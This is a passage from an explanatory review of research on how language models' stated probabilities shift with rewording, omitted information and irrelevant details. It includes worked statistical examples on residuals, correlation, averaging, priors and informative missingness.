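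Potash's questions require the model to infer a hidden fact. In one example, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often some of them have been right before. The hidden fact is whether one newspaper, which has reported that the plant will stay open, is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The correct probability that the plant closes is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, which gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307 overall.

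There are four types of case: reports from sources of varying reliability, machine faults, tables of counts, and claims made up of several linked statements. All but the count tables come in two versions, one that states every relevant probability and one that uses words such as "usually". (Potash used the count tables for a related test about the effects of interventions, and the results below exclude them.)

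Potash asked for each probability in a separate call, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The size of a contradiction, called the residual, is the log odds of the model's direct answer minus the log odds of the probability implied by its other answers. If a model gave the plant a 40% chance of closing but its other answers implied 30.7%, the residual would be about 0.41.

A residual can differ from zero because the model's answers fluctuate or because its judgments really are inconsistent. Potash separates these using the three wordings. Two invented cases show how this works:

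| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.09 |
| Case B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

1. Calculate the variance of the three residuals for each case. Here the variances are 0.09 and 0.01.
2. Average these variances over the cases, which gives 0.05. The square root, 0.22, is the rewording noise.
3. Square each case's mean residual and average the squares: (0.0² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.18.
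4. Subtract a third of the average variance: 0.18 − 0.05 / 3 = 0.163. A mean of three noisy numbers still has a third of their variance, so its square would be positive on average even for a model with no real inconsistency.
5. Take the square root, or zero if the result is negative. This gives a persistent residual of 0.40.

In case A the answers are unstable but contradict each other in no consistent direction, while in case B the contradictions go in the same direction no matter how the question begins.

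Potash applied this method to seven models, using 83 sets of questions from 57 cases. The last column of this table gives the average difference between the direct answer and the implied one, calculated from a larger set of 90 cases with one wording each.

| Model | Rewording noise (log odds) | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Average difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 1.5 |
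| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 3.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 6.1 |

Near 50%, a shift of 0.16 in log odds is about 4 percentage points and a shift of 0.64 is about 15. For every model in the table, the rewording noise was larger than the persistent residual, though only slightly for DeepSeek. GLM and Gemini had similar noise. By the point estimates, Gemini's contradictions persisted across wordings much more than GLM's, but the intervals overlap, so this difference is uncertain.

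The noise figures don't show how far a single probability moves when the question is reworded. Each residual combines at least five answers, all of which may vary. Shifts can also cancel out. If a new wording raises both the direct answer and the implied one from 30% to 40%, the residual is zero under both wordings, even though users would see a different number.

Potash also asked each question only once in each wording, so the "rewording noise" includes variation that would have appeared even if the wording had stayed the same. For most reasoning models, the experimenter can't reduce this variation by lowering the temperature. If a wording shifted the residual by the same amount in every case, that shift would also count as noise, although repeating the wording would not average it away.

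For six of the seven models, rewording noise was higher when the case used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. For Claude Opus 5.5, it was 0.07 when the case stated every probability and 0.43 when it did not. Grok was the exception, at 0.63 with numbers and 0.41 with words. A model that has every number can do the same calculation however the question begins, but it has to choose a number for a word like "usually", and its choice may vary.

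More reasoning did not seem to help. Potash compared the three wordings of the same question and found no sign that the one that produced the longest reasoning had a smaller residual. The models did not all run at the same effort setting, but that can't explain the result because the comparison is within each model.

### Asking about the answer or asking about confidence

Many studies ask a model how likely its own answer is to be correct. They usually ask two questions, such as "Which element has the symbol Ti?" and then "What is the probability that your answer is correct?" In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested rewordings of both, using four sets of factual questions and 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

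Their ten ways of asking for an answer varied the instruction but kept the factual question the same. In a separate experiment, they kept the answer instruction fixed and asked about confidence in seven ways. These used scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100% and 0 to 10, replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or had the model choose from 13 phrases between "Almost No Chance" and "Almost Certain", presented once as a plain list and once as a multiple-choice question.

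For each factual question, Xia and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the printed probabilities across prompts. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation.

| | Robustness score | Average standard deviation, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction for the answer varied | 0.986 | 1.4 |
| Question about confidence varied | 0.913 | 8.7 |

Changing the question about confidence made printed probabilities vary about six times as much as changing the first instruction did. Xia and colleagues suggest that this is because the answer usually stays the same when the first instruction changes. If the model answers "titanium" either way, the text before the confidence question is nearly identical, so the model tends to print the same number. Changing the confidence question directly alters the instructions for producing that number.

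They did not test this explanation. The first score also favours stability because it includes only prompts whose answers meant the same as the answer to the standard prompt. These made up 64% to 88% of prompts, depending on the question set.

The seven questions about confidence are also not exact paraphrases. The highest verbal answer, "Almost Certain", counts as 0.95, so a model that answers 100% five times and "Almost Certain" twice gets a standard deviation of about 2.3 points even if its confidence stays the same. The "certainty" prompt, as printed, also asks for a number between 0 and 10, so it may change the scale as well as the word. Answers to equivalent questions on one numerical scale would probably vary by less than 8.7 points.

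A low average can hide extreme changes in a few cases. For example, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the same answer to a question about the symbol Ti under all ten instructions, but printed a confidence of 1.00 five times and 0.00 five times. A model that did this on one question in 36 and kept its confidence constant on each of the others would have an average standard deviation of 1.4 points, the same as the overall result.

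The printed probabilities were also not very responsive to differences between answers. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the model's confidence in them. Confidence differed more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones, by 0.084 when both answers were right or both were wrong and by 0.089 when only one was right, so it hardly mattered whether the answers differed in correctness.

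By contrast, these figures were 0.231 and 0.347 for the probability the model assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was true. This method was somewhat less stable when the instruction for the answer changed, with robustness scores of 0.93 to 0.95. Printed probabilities therefore seem to be highly stable partly because the model tends to print similar numbers for everything.

### Which part of the request matters

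Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and added the parts of the prompt in stages to see which part made the token score better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

| Text before the answer | AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|
| Question followed by "Answer:" | 0.568 |
| Same, but "Answer:" opens the model's reply | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess added | about 0.72 |
| Full prompt, which also asks for a probability | 0.757 |

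Most of the improvement came with the instruction to give a short guess, possibly because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable even when it is correct. Asking for a probability as well made only a small further difference. Two experimenters could therefore both report reading token probabilities "without asking for confidence" and still get very different results if only one of them asked for a short guess.

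Kim and Kang also had models print a probability for each answer they were given. On a set of trivia questions that lists several accepted forms of every answer, the models gave the standard form a probability 11.4 percentage points higher on average than the first alternative form. The gap was 15.2 points when the two forms were different strings and practically zero when they were identical.

For comparison, across their experiments a correct answer in its standard form got only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. The models did respond to content, since they gave answers to a different question only 18% on average. But they were fairly poor at rejecting plausible mistakes, and the form of a correct answer could matter more than whether an answer was correct.

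The standard form matched a model's own correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative. The models may therefore have been more confident in familiar phrasing. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

### High correlation with a shift in level

Researchers often compare two prompts by correlating the probabilities they produce. Xia and colleagues did this for their seven questions about confidence. Larger models had more consistent confidence across prompts, and correlations were higher when the rewording changed the scale or single words than when it switched to verbal phrases. A high correlation means that cases with relatively high probabilities under one prompt also tend to have relatively high ones under the other, but the probabilities themselves can still differ.

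Consider four patients and two wordings of the request:

| Patient | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The correlation is exactly 1, although every patient's probability rises by 20 percentage points. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes any constant shift or uniform stretching. If the clinic reviews everyone above 0.10, patient 1 gets a review under the second wording but not under the first.

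Without any shift in level, a high correlation still allows large differences between individual probabilities. If both sets have standard deviation s and correlation r, the standard deviation of the differences is

s √(2(1 − r)).

With s = 0.25 and r = 0.90, this is 0.11, so a typical patient's probability would change by roughly 10 points. The correlation can be high despite such changes if the patients are very different from one another, but it would be much lower for the same changes in a group of similar patients. To find out whether a wording matters, an experimenter should report the average shift and the spread of the individual shifts as well as the correlation.

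Judging whether a change in level is justified requires comparing the estimates with the truth. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, state their confidence in answers to 783 questions about dated facts, with and without web search. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 76% to 91%, so some increase in confidence would have been reasonable. But across the models, confidence became inflated and calibration got worse, which a correlation between the two sets of confidence scores could not have shown.

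A constant shift between two known prompts is easier to correct than a change in the order of the cases. Dixon corrected such a shift by fitting a separate formula to each prompt, but no single formula that preserves order can undo a change in order. In Kim and Kang's results, changing the context both raised the token scores and changed which answers ranked highest.

### What averaging over paraphrases can repair

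If wording moves a probability in unpredictable directions, an obvious remedy is to ask in several ways and take the average. Random variation shrinks when someone averages over more wordings, but an error that every wording shares stays the same. Suppose that n is the standard deviation of the variation between wordings and b is the typical size of the shared error. With K independent wordings, the typical remaining error is

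√(b² + n² / K).

Potash's estimates allow a rough calculation for contradictions. This table uses rewording noise as n and the persistent residual as b, in log odds.

| Model | One wording | Three wordings | Ten wordings | Limit with very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

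Averaging across wordings would greatly reduce GLM's contradiction, but DeepSeek would still have about two thirds of its original contradiction with any number of wordings. These limits are uncertain because the intervals for the remaining contradiction are wide. Part of the noise is ordinary variation between runs, which repeating a single wording would reduce just as well.

Potash found that most models' persistent contradictions differed in direction from case to case, so adding a fixed amount to every one of a model's answers would improve some and make others worse.

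The formula also assumes that the wordings vary independently, which may not be true if one model writes them all. In Priest's experiment, the choice of paraphrasing model accounted for 47% of the variance in Jev's monetary probability within a complaint. Averaging over all 36 versions from one model would not reduce that part, so the standard deviation could fall by at most about 31%. It may therefore be more useful to average ten paraphrases from several models than a hundred from one model.

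Priest tested two remedies on 500 complaints. The first was to have GPT-4o-mini rewrite every version in one plain, neutral style before the decision. This did not clearly make outcomes more consistent. The average difference between two versions went from 0.147 to 0.138 for GPT-4o-mini, which may be chance, and from 0.084 to 0.085 for Jev. The standard style was also not neutral for Jev, since versions in the style of older writers received slightly more generous outcomes before the rewriting and slightly less generous ones after it.

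The second remedy was to rewrite each version in three styles and average the resulting probabilities. This reduced the average difference by 18% for GPT-4o-mini, to 0.120, and by 19% for Jev, to 0.068. Averaging would have reduced the differences by about 42% if the three probabilities had varied independently. The reduction was probably smaller because all three rewrites started from the same text and kept some of its peculiarities. After averaging, editing the facts still moved the probabilities about 96% as much as before.

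The benefit almost disappeared when Priest looked at decisions about money. With a majority vote over the three styles, two versions led to different decisions 3.6% of the time instead of 4.1% for GPT-4o-mini, and 1.9% instead of 2.3% for Jev. Most complaints were probably not close to the threshold, and smoothing a score does not help much with the few that were.

Greater stability also doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, as Paleka and colleagues found when they combined forecasts. If a model answers 80% under every wording when the correct probability is 50%, the average will be stable but 30 points too high. Averaging also can't correct the error when paraphrases change the evidence in the same direction.

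The experimenter also has to choose whether to average probabilities or log odds. If two wordings give 2% and 50%, the mean of the probabilities is 26%, but averaging the log odds and converting back gives about 12%. Averaging log odds makes sense if the variation is roughly symmetrical on that scale, but it requires a rule for printed answers of 0% and 100%, whose log odds are infinite. As with the equivalence margin, the experimenter should choose before seeing the results.

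### Wording and statistical priors

Averaging needs particular care when the model supplies a prior for a statistical analysis, because a prior includes an uncertainty as well as a best guess. Suppose a researcher asks about a drug's effect in two equivalent ways and gets priors with means of 0.2 and 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging the means and standard deviations separately gives a prior with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. This prior is as narrow as the originals, even though their means are four standard deviations apart.

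A better method is to treat both priors as possible. The variance of the combined prior is the average of the original variances plus the variance of their means:

0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

Its standard deviation is 0.22, more than twice as large, because it now includes the disagreement between wordings. The data will therefore have more influence on the result.

In a small study, this makes a substantial difference. Suppose that the data alone suggest an effect of 0.0, with a standard error of 0.2. A standard Bayesian calculation weights the prior and the data by the inverse of their variances, with these results:

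| Prior | Estimated effect after seeing the data |
|---|---|
| First wording: mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Second wording: mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Both numbers averaged: mean 0.4, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Combined prior, treated as normal: mean 0.4, standard deviation 0.22 | 0.18 |

The two original wordings lead to estimates that differ by a factor of three, and a reader who saw only one of them would not know this. The combined prior does not show which wording was right, and it can still be wrong if both wordings share an error. If the study were much larger, with a standard error of 0.02, the first two estimates would be about 0.01 and 0.02, and the wording would hardly matter.

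## What a probability should do when information is left out

If a rewrite preserves the information in a prompt, the probability should always stay the same. Deleting a line, however, should sometimes change the probability a lot and sometimes not at all, and some deletions leave a question with no single correct answer. An experimenter has to work out which case applies before counting a change as a success or a failure.

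### Kinds of omission

In another made-up clinic, 300 of 1,000 patients are urgent and nurses take everyone's temperature. Fever occurs in 80% of the urgent patients (240 people) and 20% of the others (140), so the probability that a patient with a fever is urgent is 240 / 380, or 0.63. The prompt for one such patient includes the fever, a record number, the share of patients who are urgent and a definition of "urgent". This table shows what should happen to the probability when an experimenter deletes one of these items from the prompt.

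| Deleted item | Kind of omission | Correct probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Fever", when "39.8 °C" remains | Redundant | 0.63 |
| The record number | Irrelevant | 0.63 |
| The whole temperature line, for reasons unrelated to the patient | Relevant evidence | 0.30 |
| "30% of patients here are urgent" | Base rate | Depends on what the reader knows about clinics |
| "Urgent means needing a doctor within an hour" | Definition | Depends on what the reader takes "urgent" to mean |

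Whether a line is redundant depends on the rest of the prompt. If a nurse's note and a referral letter give the same temperature reading, deleting it from one should leave the probability at 0.63, but deleting it from both should lower the probability to 0.30. An experimenter who deleted only one line at a time could wrongly conclude that the model ignores temperature. A line can also be redundant because the model learned the same fact in training.

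Deleting relevant evidence can move the probability in either direction. A patient without a fever is urgent with probability 60 / 620, or 0.10, so deleting "no fever" should raise the estimate to 0.30. The estimate should match what the remaining evidence supports, which is usually not 50%.

If a prompt omits the base rate, readers have to assume one. In this clinic, a fever multiplies the odds of "urgent" by four, so a reader who assumes that 5% of patients are urgent should answer 0.17, and one who assumes 50% should answer 0.80. Neither reader has made a mistake, but an experimenter can still check how the model uses the evidence. The absence of a fever divides the odds by four, so the odds with a fever should be 16 times the odds without one at any given base rate.

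Deleting a definition changes the question. If 300 patients need a doctor within an hour and 600 need one the same day, a reader who takes "urgent" to mean "the same day" should give a higher probability from the same record. Deleting an instruction about format, such as "answer with a percentage", should leave the probability alone, though it may change how the model expresses it. (When Dixon deleted the evidence, the prior and the definitions from his market cases, only the loss of the evidence clearly increased the average error.)

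### When a missing record is evidence

Real records usually have gaps for a reason. Suppose that the nurses in this clinic no longer take everyone's temperature. They record it for 90% of urgent patients and 45% of the others, because they tend to notice who looks ill. Within each group, their choice doesn't depend on whether the patient has a fever. Each prompt now picks out a different set of patients:

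| Temperature line in the prompt | Urgent patients | Other patients | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fever" | 216 | 63 | 0.77 |
| "No fever" | 54 | 252 | 0.18 |
| "Not measured" | 30 | 385 | 0.07 |
| Deleted from every record by the experimenter | 300 | 700 | 0.30 |

A missing measurement lowers the probability of "urgent" from 0.30 to 0.07, below the 0.18 for a normal temperature. A recorded fever now raises the probability to 0.77, compared with 0.63 when nurses measured everyone, because it also shows that a nurse thought the temperature worth measuring.

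A prompt with no temperature line can therefore carry different information from one with "not measured". If readers know that the clinic's software leaves out the line only when nobody took the temperature, the two are equivalent and the answer is 0.07 for both. If the experimenter removed the line from every record, the answer is 0.30. If the experimenter removed it from a random half of the records and readers can't tell these from the records without a measurement, the answer is 165 / 707.5, or 0.23. In Blackwell's terms, anyone can turn "not measured" into a missing line by deleting it, but a reader who sees no line can't always tell whether the temperature was measured.

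Statisticians call such gaps informative missingness. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, define it as a case where

P(outcome | recorded values, pattern of gaps) ≠ P(outcome | recorded values).

Doctors order some laboratory tests only when they are worried, so the absence of a test may be informative. For example, measuring the gases in arterial blood is invasive, and doctors typically reserve it for patients in acute respiratory distress. Researchers tested whether language models use this information, with the records of 500 emergency patients in a coronary care unit. The models received laboratory results from the first 48 hours and printed the probability that the patient would die in hospital. A conventional statistical model predicted deaths better when its inputs also showed which tests were missing, so the missing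 tests did contain information.

One prompt listed only the available results, and another listed every test with "Not measured" beside the missing ones. Two more prompts added either a vaguer instruction to work out from the context whether the missing results meant anything, or an explicit one saying that doctors may leave out a test because the patient is stable. The table gives the log loss for four sizes of the open model Qwen3, with no example patients in the prompt. Lower is better, and answering 50% for every patient would score 0.693.

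| Model size | Gaps left out | "Not measured" | Vague instruction | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| 8 billion | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| 14 billion | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| 32 billion | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |

This comparison works even though nobody knows each patient's true risk. Expected log loss is the sum of the unavoidable uncertainty about who will die and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true risks and the model's estimates. The unavoidable uncertainty is the same for every prompt, so the difference in log loss between two prompts estimates the difference in their divergence.

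Marking the gaps made almost no difference on average, though results improved for some patients and worsened for others. Part of that variation may be noise, since each model gave only five randomly sampled answers per patient. The explicit instruction improved all four models by 0.08 to 0.21 compared with "Not measured" alone, while the vague instruction made the two largest models worse. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that these models do not use missing tests without help but can follow an explanation of what a missing test means.

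The improvement may have a simpler explanation. Telling a model that gaps indicate stability also hints that risks are low. If the models overestimated the risk of nearly every patient, this hint would improve their scores even if their estimates did not depend on which tests were missing. The vague instruction tended to raise the larger models' risk estimates as it made them less accurate, which fits this explanation. Randomly swapping the "Not measured" labels between patients would help settle the question, because the improvement should disappear if it depends on which tests were actually missing.

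Prompts with 50 example patients and their outcomes provide better evidence that models can learn from gaps. With these prompts, marking the gaps reduced the smallest model's log loss from 0.836 to 0.602. The 8- and 14-billion models improved by smaller amounts, and the largest did not improve. But the examples also led the models to assign a very high risk of death to some severely ill patients who survived.

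Kobayashi and colleagues point out that if a patient typed part of a blood test into a chatbot, the missing results would reflect what the patient understood or chose to copy. Telling the chatbot that missing tests indicate stability would then be wrong.

### Silence and unmentioned causes

Forecasters face the same problem with news. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), a study of forecasting with and without added news, quotes a model's reasoning about a company's leadership, which includes "The absence of recent news increases confidence". This reasoning holds only if someone looked for news. Suppose that 10% of chief executives leave in a given year, and that rumours circulate about 70% of those who leave and 5% of those who stay. A forecaster who searches and finds no rumours should lower the probability from 10% to about 3%. If nobody searched, the probability should stay at 10%.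 A prompt could avoid the ambiguity by stating either that a search found no recent reports or that no search took place.

A prompt can also leave out possible causes. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models descriptions of two independent causes that can each produce the same effect, and asked for probabilities from 0 to 100. The descriptions came from an earlier experiment with 48 students. They contained no base rates, so there was no exact correct answer. To summarize each model's judgments, Dettki and colleagues fitted a formula in which the probability of the effect, with one cause present and the other absent, is

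1 − (1 − b)(1 − m).

Here m is the strength of the cause, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. Measured by the difference between m and b, most models gave the stated causes more weight than the students did, and some Gemini models attributed the effect almost entirely to them.

Whether a model allows for unmentioned causes can have a large effect on a diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a symptom that either of two diseases can cause, and a test has ruled out one of them. If nothing else can cause the symptom, the patient must have the other disease. If something else can, the other disease is less certain. Its probability is only 0.81 if it was 0.5 beforehand, the disease has a 0.8 chance of causing the symptom (m), and unmentioned causes have a 0.2 chance of doing so (b). Dettki and colleagues note that their prompts did not specify whether to consider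 unmentioned causes, so the models may have interpreted the task differently from the students. A doctor who wants the model to consider other causes should ask it to.

### Whether uncertainty grows as context disappears

In multiple imputation, statisticians fill each gap in a dataset several times with different plausible values and repeat the analysis for each version. The more information is missing, the more the results should vary. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) applies this idea to language models by treating repeated answers to a question as different ways of filling in the missing context.

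Van Buuren used 400 passages from SQuAD, a public dataset of questions whose short answers appear in an accompanying text. GPT-4o-mini answered one question per passage ten times at each of five levels of context, from the whole passage to none of it. The levels in between kept only the beginning of the passage. For each set of ten answers, he measured the share that matched the most frequent one, which he calls confidence, and the entropy.

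Three questions about Super Bowl 50 show how differently answers can respond when the passage disappears:

- Asked which team represented the AFC, one of the two American football conferences, the model still answered "Denver Broncos" every time. It knew this already, so the passage was redundant.
- Asked what AFC stands for, it switched from "American Football Conference" to an Asian football body.
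- Asked about the game's theme, it went from always giving the correct answer, "Golden anniversary", to a mixture of guesses.

Of the 400 questions, 54 followed the first pattern, 41 the second and 175 the third, while the other 130 fitted none. The AFC question is a case of a deleted definition, because without the passage, "AFC" could refer to Asian football. That answer is reasonable, but the model's answers should not all agree on it, since nothing in the question rules out the American meaning. A user who judged the model's certainty by how often its answers agreed would not notice the problem.

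Entropy rose steadily as context was removed. On average, answers had about 80% less entropy with the full passage than without it. Confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. In a subset of 148 questions where the answer clearly depended on the passage, accuracy dropped to 0.05 but confidence only to 0.52. Van Buuren concludes that entropy is the more responsive measure.

Confidence in the subset did fall, though, from 1.00 to 0.52. It started at 1.00 because a question qualified only if it had almost no entropy with the full passage, which with ten answers requires all ten to agree. Questions also had to show a large fall in accuracy and substantial entropy without context, and van Buuren acknowledges that the selection rules partly produce the subset's entropy results. Across all 400 questions, entropy had a modest advantage. With half the passage, it explained 24% of the variation in accuracy,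 compared with 19% for confidence.

Leaving out information should also increase uncertainty only on average. In the clinic where nurses measure everyone, deleting the temperature should raise the average entropy from 0.45 to 0.61 nats. But for patients with a fever, entropy should fall from 0.66 to 0.61 nats, because the probability moves from 0.63 to 0.30, which is further from 0.5. An experimenter who expected less certainty after every deletion would mark correct answers for these patients as wrong.

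The probability of the model's chosen answer may hardly change when evidence is removed. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) deleted either a sentence that supported the answer or an equally long one from the same paragraph that did not. Their main test used four open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 2,414 questions that require facts from several passages. In earlier trials, both deletions left the answer unchanged in 63% to 78% of pairs.

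For pairs with unchanged answers, Lei and Liu checked whether three measures changed more after removing the supporting sentence than after removing the other one. By chance, this would happen half the time.

| Measure | Larger change after losing the supporting sentence |
|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of the original answer | 53.9% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between next-token distributions | 70.3% |
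| Lei and Liu's measure | 82.7% |

Lei and Liu's measure is 1 minus the correlation between the log-probabilities of every token in the vocabulary before and after the deletion. It gives improbable tokens as much weight as probable ones, and the signal remained when they ignored the 1,000 most probable tokens. A deletion can therefore change the probabilities of answers the model would almost never give, while hardly changing the probability a user would read.

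That stability is not always a mistake, because the model may already know the answer or another sentence may support it. Lei and Liu say their labels mark sentences that support an answer, not necessarily ones it needs. But prior knowledge does not seem to be the usual reason. On another set of questions, they tested models with the full context, with too little information, and with only unnecessary text removed. When a model gave the same answer all three times, it was correct only 15% to 29% of the time.

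### Warnings and missing answer options

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) studied how five models respond to uncertain or missing clinical information, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each model chose an answer and printed its confidence. In one experiment, the researchers added warnings of increasing strength, ending with a note that the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis. In another, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

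| Model | Confidence, no warning | Confidence, strongest warning | Confidence, correct option removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 69.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 89.5% | 86.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.8% | 89.5% | 97.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 23.8% |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that confidence is largely insensitive to the loss of clinical information, but neither experiment removed any clinical facts from the questions. The warnings hardly affected accuracy, so they gave little reason for confidence to fall. Most of the models were overconfident and would have benefited from lower confidence, but GPT-5's confidence was already slightly below its accuracy. Small changes in average confidence also had some practical effect. With the strongest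 warning, the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini got wrong with high confidence fell from 24.8% to 16.2%.

Removing the correct option leaves the question with all the evidence needed to answer it. A doctor who knew the answer would notice that it was missing, but might hesitate to choose "insufficient information". "None of these" would have been a more accurate option, and models might have chosen it more often. The results for the two small open models are still worrying, because their confidence rose when every remaining answer except "insufficient information" was wrong. GPT-5's confidence fell by about 12 points.

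To test directly how a model handles missing clinical information, a researcher could delete a decisive finding from a patient's description and compare the model's new probability with the one the remaining findings support. Exam questions often test general knowledge, such as which drug treats a disease, so they may contain no decisive finding to delete.

### Irrelevant details and the dilution effect

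Adding an irrelevant detail, like deleting one, should leave the probability unchanged, but people often change their estimates. In the dilution effect, which Richard Nisbett and colleagues described in 1981, uninformative details weaken the influence of useful evidence. Someone who correctly gives a patient with a fever a probability of 0.63 might say 0.55 after learning that the patient's record number is even. This is possibly because people average the strength of the evidence when they should add it, so an uninformative detail lowers the average.

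A common reply is that these people are being reasonable. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers in a cooperative conversation normally mention only what is relevant, and that listeners rely on this. If a doctor mentions in a three-line note that the patient is left-handed, a colleague might well suspect that it matters. The doctor's decision to include it is evidence, as is a nurse's decision not to take a temperature. On this view, psychologists who add useless facts to a description are breaking a rule that their participants have good reason to trust.

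Experiments with coloured balls drawn from urns weaken this reply, because participants know how likely each colour is and can work out that some draws are uninformative. The results are mixed. According to the review in *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), Troutman and Shanteau found in 1977 that uninformative draws shifted people's estimates towards 50%, but LaBella and Koehler found in 2004 that people who revised their estimates step by step largely ignored such draws.

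Albertazzi and colleagues then ran their own experiment. One group of participants repeatedly estimated which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, and another estimated which of two urns a series of balls came from. Participants knew how likely each type of clue or ball was in either case. Some clues were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty, and white balls were equally likely from either urn. A third group read the theft story, but in place of each useless clue they received a message that there was no new information.

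| Response to an uninformative signal | Story with useless clues | Urn with white balls | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised the estimate | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average revision, in percentage points | 14.2 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Participants who best fitted a rule of returning to 50% | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

People who received "no information" messages still revised their estimates by about 5 points, which gives a baseline for noise. After white balls, the revisions were twice as large. The balls were drawn at random, so the extra movement is hard to explain by people assuming that speakers mention only relevant facts. Useless clues in a story had an even larger effect, which fits the idea that people expect a story's details to matter. Both explanations may therefore be partly right. Many participants also went beyond dilution, returning to exactly 50% even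 when earlier clues strongly favoured one suspect.

Research on language models has often measured how irrelevant text affects accuracy. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added 1 to 15 irrelevant quantities to arithmetic problems. On five-step problems, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1 and from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta. Final-answer accuracy fell less. The irrelevant quantities resembled the useful ones, and both models are now old.

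Average accuracy can also hide changes in probability. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before questions from four benchmarks. For each question, they used 20 replies without the extra text and 20 with it to estimate each model's chance of answering correctly in each condition. They resampled the replies without the extra text to estimate how much these estimates would differ by chance, and subtracted this noise floor.

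GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, but on one set of science questions, its chance of answering a given question correctly changed by 4.9 points on average. On the same set, Mistral Large 3's average accuracy fell by 3.0 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected 10% of questions fell by an average of 53.2 points. The changes were almost uncorrelated between models, so the questions do not seem to be responsible. Grice's argument does not justify these changes, because nobody could reasonably assume that random strings of letters were relevant. The changes do not look like simple dilution either, because many questions became easier for a model.

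Dettki and colleagues come closer to a test of dilution for printed probabilities. They added filler text or sentences from an unrelated story to their descriptions of causes and effects, and looked at a pattern called explaining away. If either rain or a sprinkler could have made a lawn wet, learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain less likely. Dettki and colleagues measured how much the probability of one cause fell when the other was present:

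P(rain | wet lawn, sprinkler off) − P(rain | wet lawn, sprinkler on).

Irrelevant text made this difference smaller in many models. They responded less to a useful fact, which is consistent with dilution. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored the difference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed in any condition. The students had not seen versions with irrelevant text, so the experiment can't show whether models are more or less distractible than people. It also can't show whether a smaller difference was less accurate, because there were no exact correct answers.

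Dixon did have known posteriors, but the distances he reports for his irrelevant sentence do not show whether the estimates moved towards even odds, as they would under dilution. An experimenter could find out by adding the same irrelevant sentence to cases with high and low posteriors. Dilution should lower the high estimates and raise the low ones, while a sentence the model treats as evidence of urgency should raise both.

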